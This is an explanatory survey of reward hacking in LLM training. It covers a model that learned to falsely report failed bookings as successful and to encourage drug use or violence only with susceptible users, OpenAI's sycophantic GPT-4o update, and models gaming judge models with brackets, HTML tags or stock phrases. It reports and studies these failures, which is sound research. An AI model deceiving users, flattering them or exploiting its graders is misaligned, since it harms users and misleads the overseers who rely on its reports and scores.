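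In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in conversations of one or two turns. In a booking task, the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy task, some users wanted approval for drug use or violence, and the model learned to encourage them.

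The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that they rated harmful encouragement highly. The model learned to identify these users from the descriptions of their character and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Such a fault is hard to notice because a random sample of 50 conversations would contain no susceptible user 36% of the time, and the model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity were the same as before training.

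Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy task but improved the test scores, so the model appeared safer than it was. They also had a judge model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

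The researchers wrote the simulated users' instructions so that some would reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows what training can do when such users exist, but not how common they are. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the related problem of misalignment in models that compete for an audience.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

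One of the changes was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that this reward and other changes, including ones to memory and the use of fresher data, may each have contributed to the flattery. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. An earlier and shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account reports a comparison between the update and a version trained without the ratings, which OpenAI would need to measure their effect.

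OpenAI's test results before the launch were mostly good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. But that trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing a fault that those ratings encouraged. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its launch process and went ahead with the release.

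Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for flattery before future launches and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

### Judge models and reward models

Automatic graders also have weaknesses. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next message in everyday conversations. A judge model compared each prediction with the person's actual message, awarding up to 1 point for similar meaning and up to 1 for including all the information.

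| Training | Average log-probability of the real message | How often annotators preferred the model's message to the real one |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning first | −10.2 | 0% |
| Real messages | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real messages, with reasoning first | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the model became worse at predicting people. Its messages grew long and too accommodating, with many irrelevant details. Changing the judge's criteria usually led to new exploits. Training on the real messages solved the problem, but it teaches the model to imitate, so if the people in the recorded conversations rarely ask about allergies, the model will rarely ask either.

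*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with a reward model for mental health counselling that had learned from psychologists' preferences between replies. The scores it gave kept rising during training, but results on a separate counselling test rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of the replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. Many also ended with a question that offered two options.

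Training on longer conversations did not solve this. The counselling model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, the reward model scored each one, and the algorithm assigned the average score to all of them. The test results again rose and then fell. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model with about 15,000 new comparisons that targeted the known bad habits, but the counselling model then developed mostly different ones.

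They had more success with penalties that change during training. Every five steps, a large language model examines 32 replies and describes at most one new habit that the reward model seems to favour. A judge model checks every reply for the habits on the list, and each one it finds lowers the reply's score by 0.5 points. The final test result was 3.80 instead of 3.37. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have given 3.69, about three quarters of that gain, but the developer needs an independent test to know when to stop. Language models also graded this test, so the improvement might not be as clear to patients.

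The reference-model penalty can also help keep a model from exploiting a judge's flaws. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained on school mathematics fooled a judge with unnecessary brackets and HTML tags. Either that penalty or a penalty on large gradients prevented the worst of this.

The reference-model penalty is probably less effective against habits that look like ordinary English, because they add less to the divergence from the reference model. Suppose a model originally starts 1% of its replies with "Okay". Raising this to 60% adds about 2.1 to the divergence. For an opening that originally had a probability of one in a million, such as a string of brackets, the same rise to 60% adds about 7.6.

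### Which faults are peculiar to per-turn rewards

Most of these faults also occur with a final reward. The private codes and the repeated demands both developed under final rewards. The mathematics model fooled its judge even though it was rewarded for one complete answer. In counselling, the bad habits appeared both when the algorithm credited a single reply with its own score and when it credited four replies with their average score. A single user rating at the end of a chat would still reward flattery.

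When a developer adds rewards together, one can outweigh another, even if both are given at the end of the dialogue. Per-turn rewards increase this risk because developers usually add them to a final reward, and rewards given at every turn can easily sum to more than the final one.

Some faults depend on rewarding single utterances. A per-turn reward whose total depends on the number or order of messages can give a model a reason to prolong a conversation, split one question into two or give bad news first, which a final reward for success does not. CURIO's accuracy reward, for example, led to longer lessons.

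Per-turn rewards can also arrive before the consequences of an utterance are known. A user may give a thumbs-up to a false booking confirmation and learn only at the airport that it was false. A reward at the end of the chat would also come too early. To penalise the false confirmation, the reward would have to wait until after the trip or come from a program that checks the booking.

### How often training fails

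Case reports can't show how often such failures occur, because researchers don't usually count the training runs in which nothing went wrong. They also report only the faults they noticed, and they could easily miss a fault that appears with only 2% of users. When several things changed at once, as in the GPT-4o update, a report can't establish how much each change contributed to the failure.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, did count the uneventful runs. They trained a small model on mathematics with judge models that sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". Since the model almost never wrote such answers, the researchers first planted 14 of these patterns in its training examples. They then calculated each pattern's *exposure*,

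$$N\times p\times f,$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $p$ the probability that the model produces the pattern and $f$ the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step.

The model exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. Each time, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Hard problems are riskier because GRPO gives a large advantage to the only accepted answer in a group, even if that answer is a single bracket.

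None of the three runs without planted patterns failed. Three runs are too few to rule out a true failure rate of over 60%, but other evidence suggests that the rate was low. Before training, only 19 of 174,760 answers contained any of the patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the patterns' exposure would have been below 0.03, and in the main runs the model never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

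These figures don't carry over directly to dialogue. Language models rarely answer with a lone bracket, but they often write compliments, agreeable remarks and stock openings. If 5% of replies contained flattery and a grader wrongly rewarded half of those, the exposure with 256 replies per step would be 6.4 wrongly rewarded replies, even if nobody had planted any flattery.
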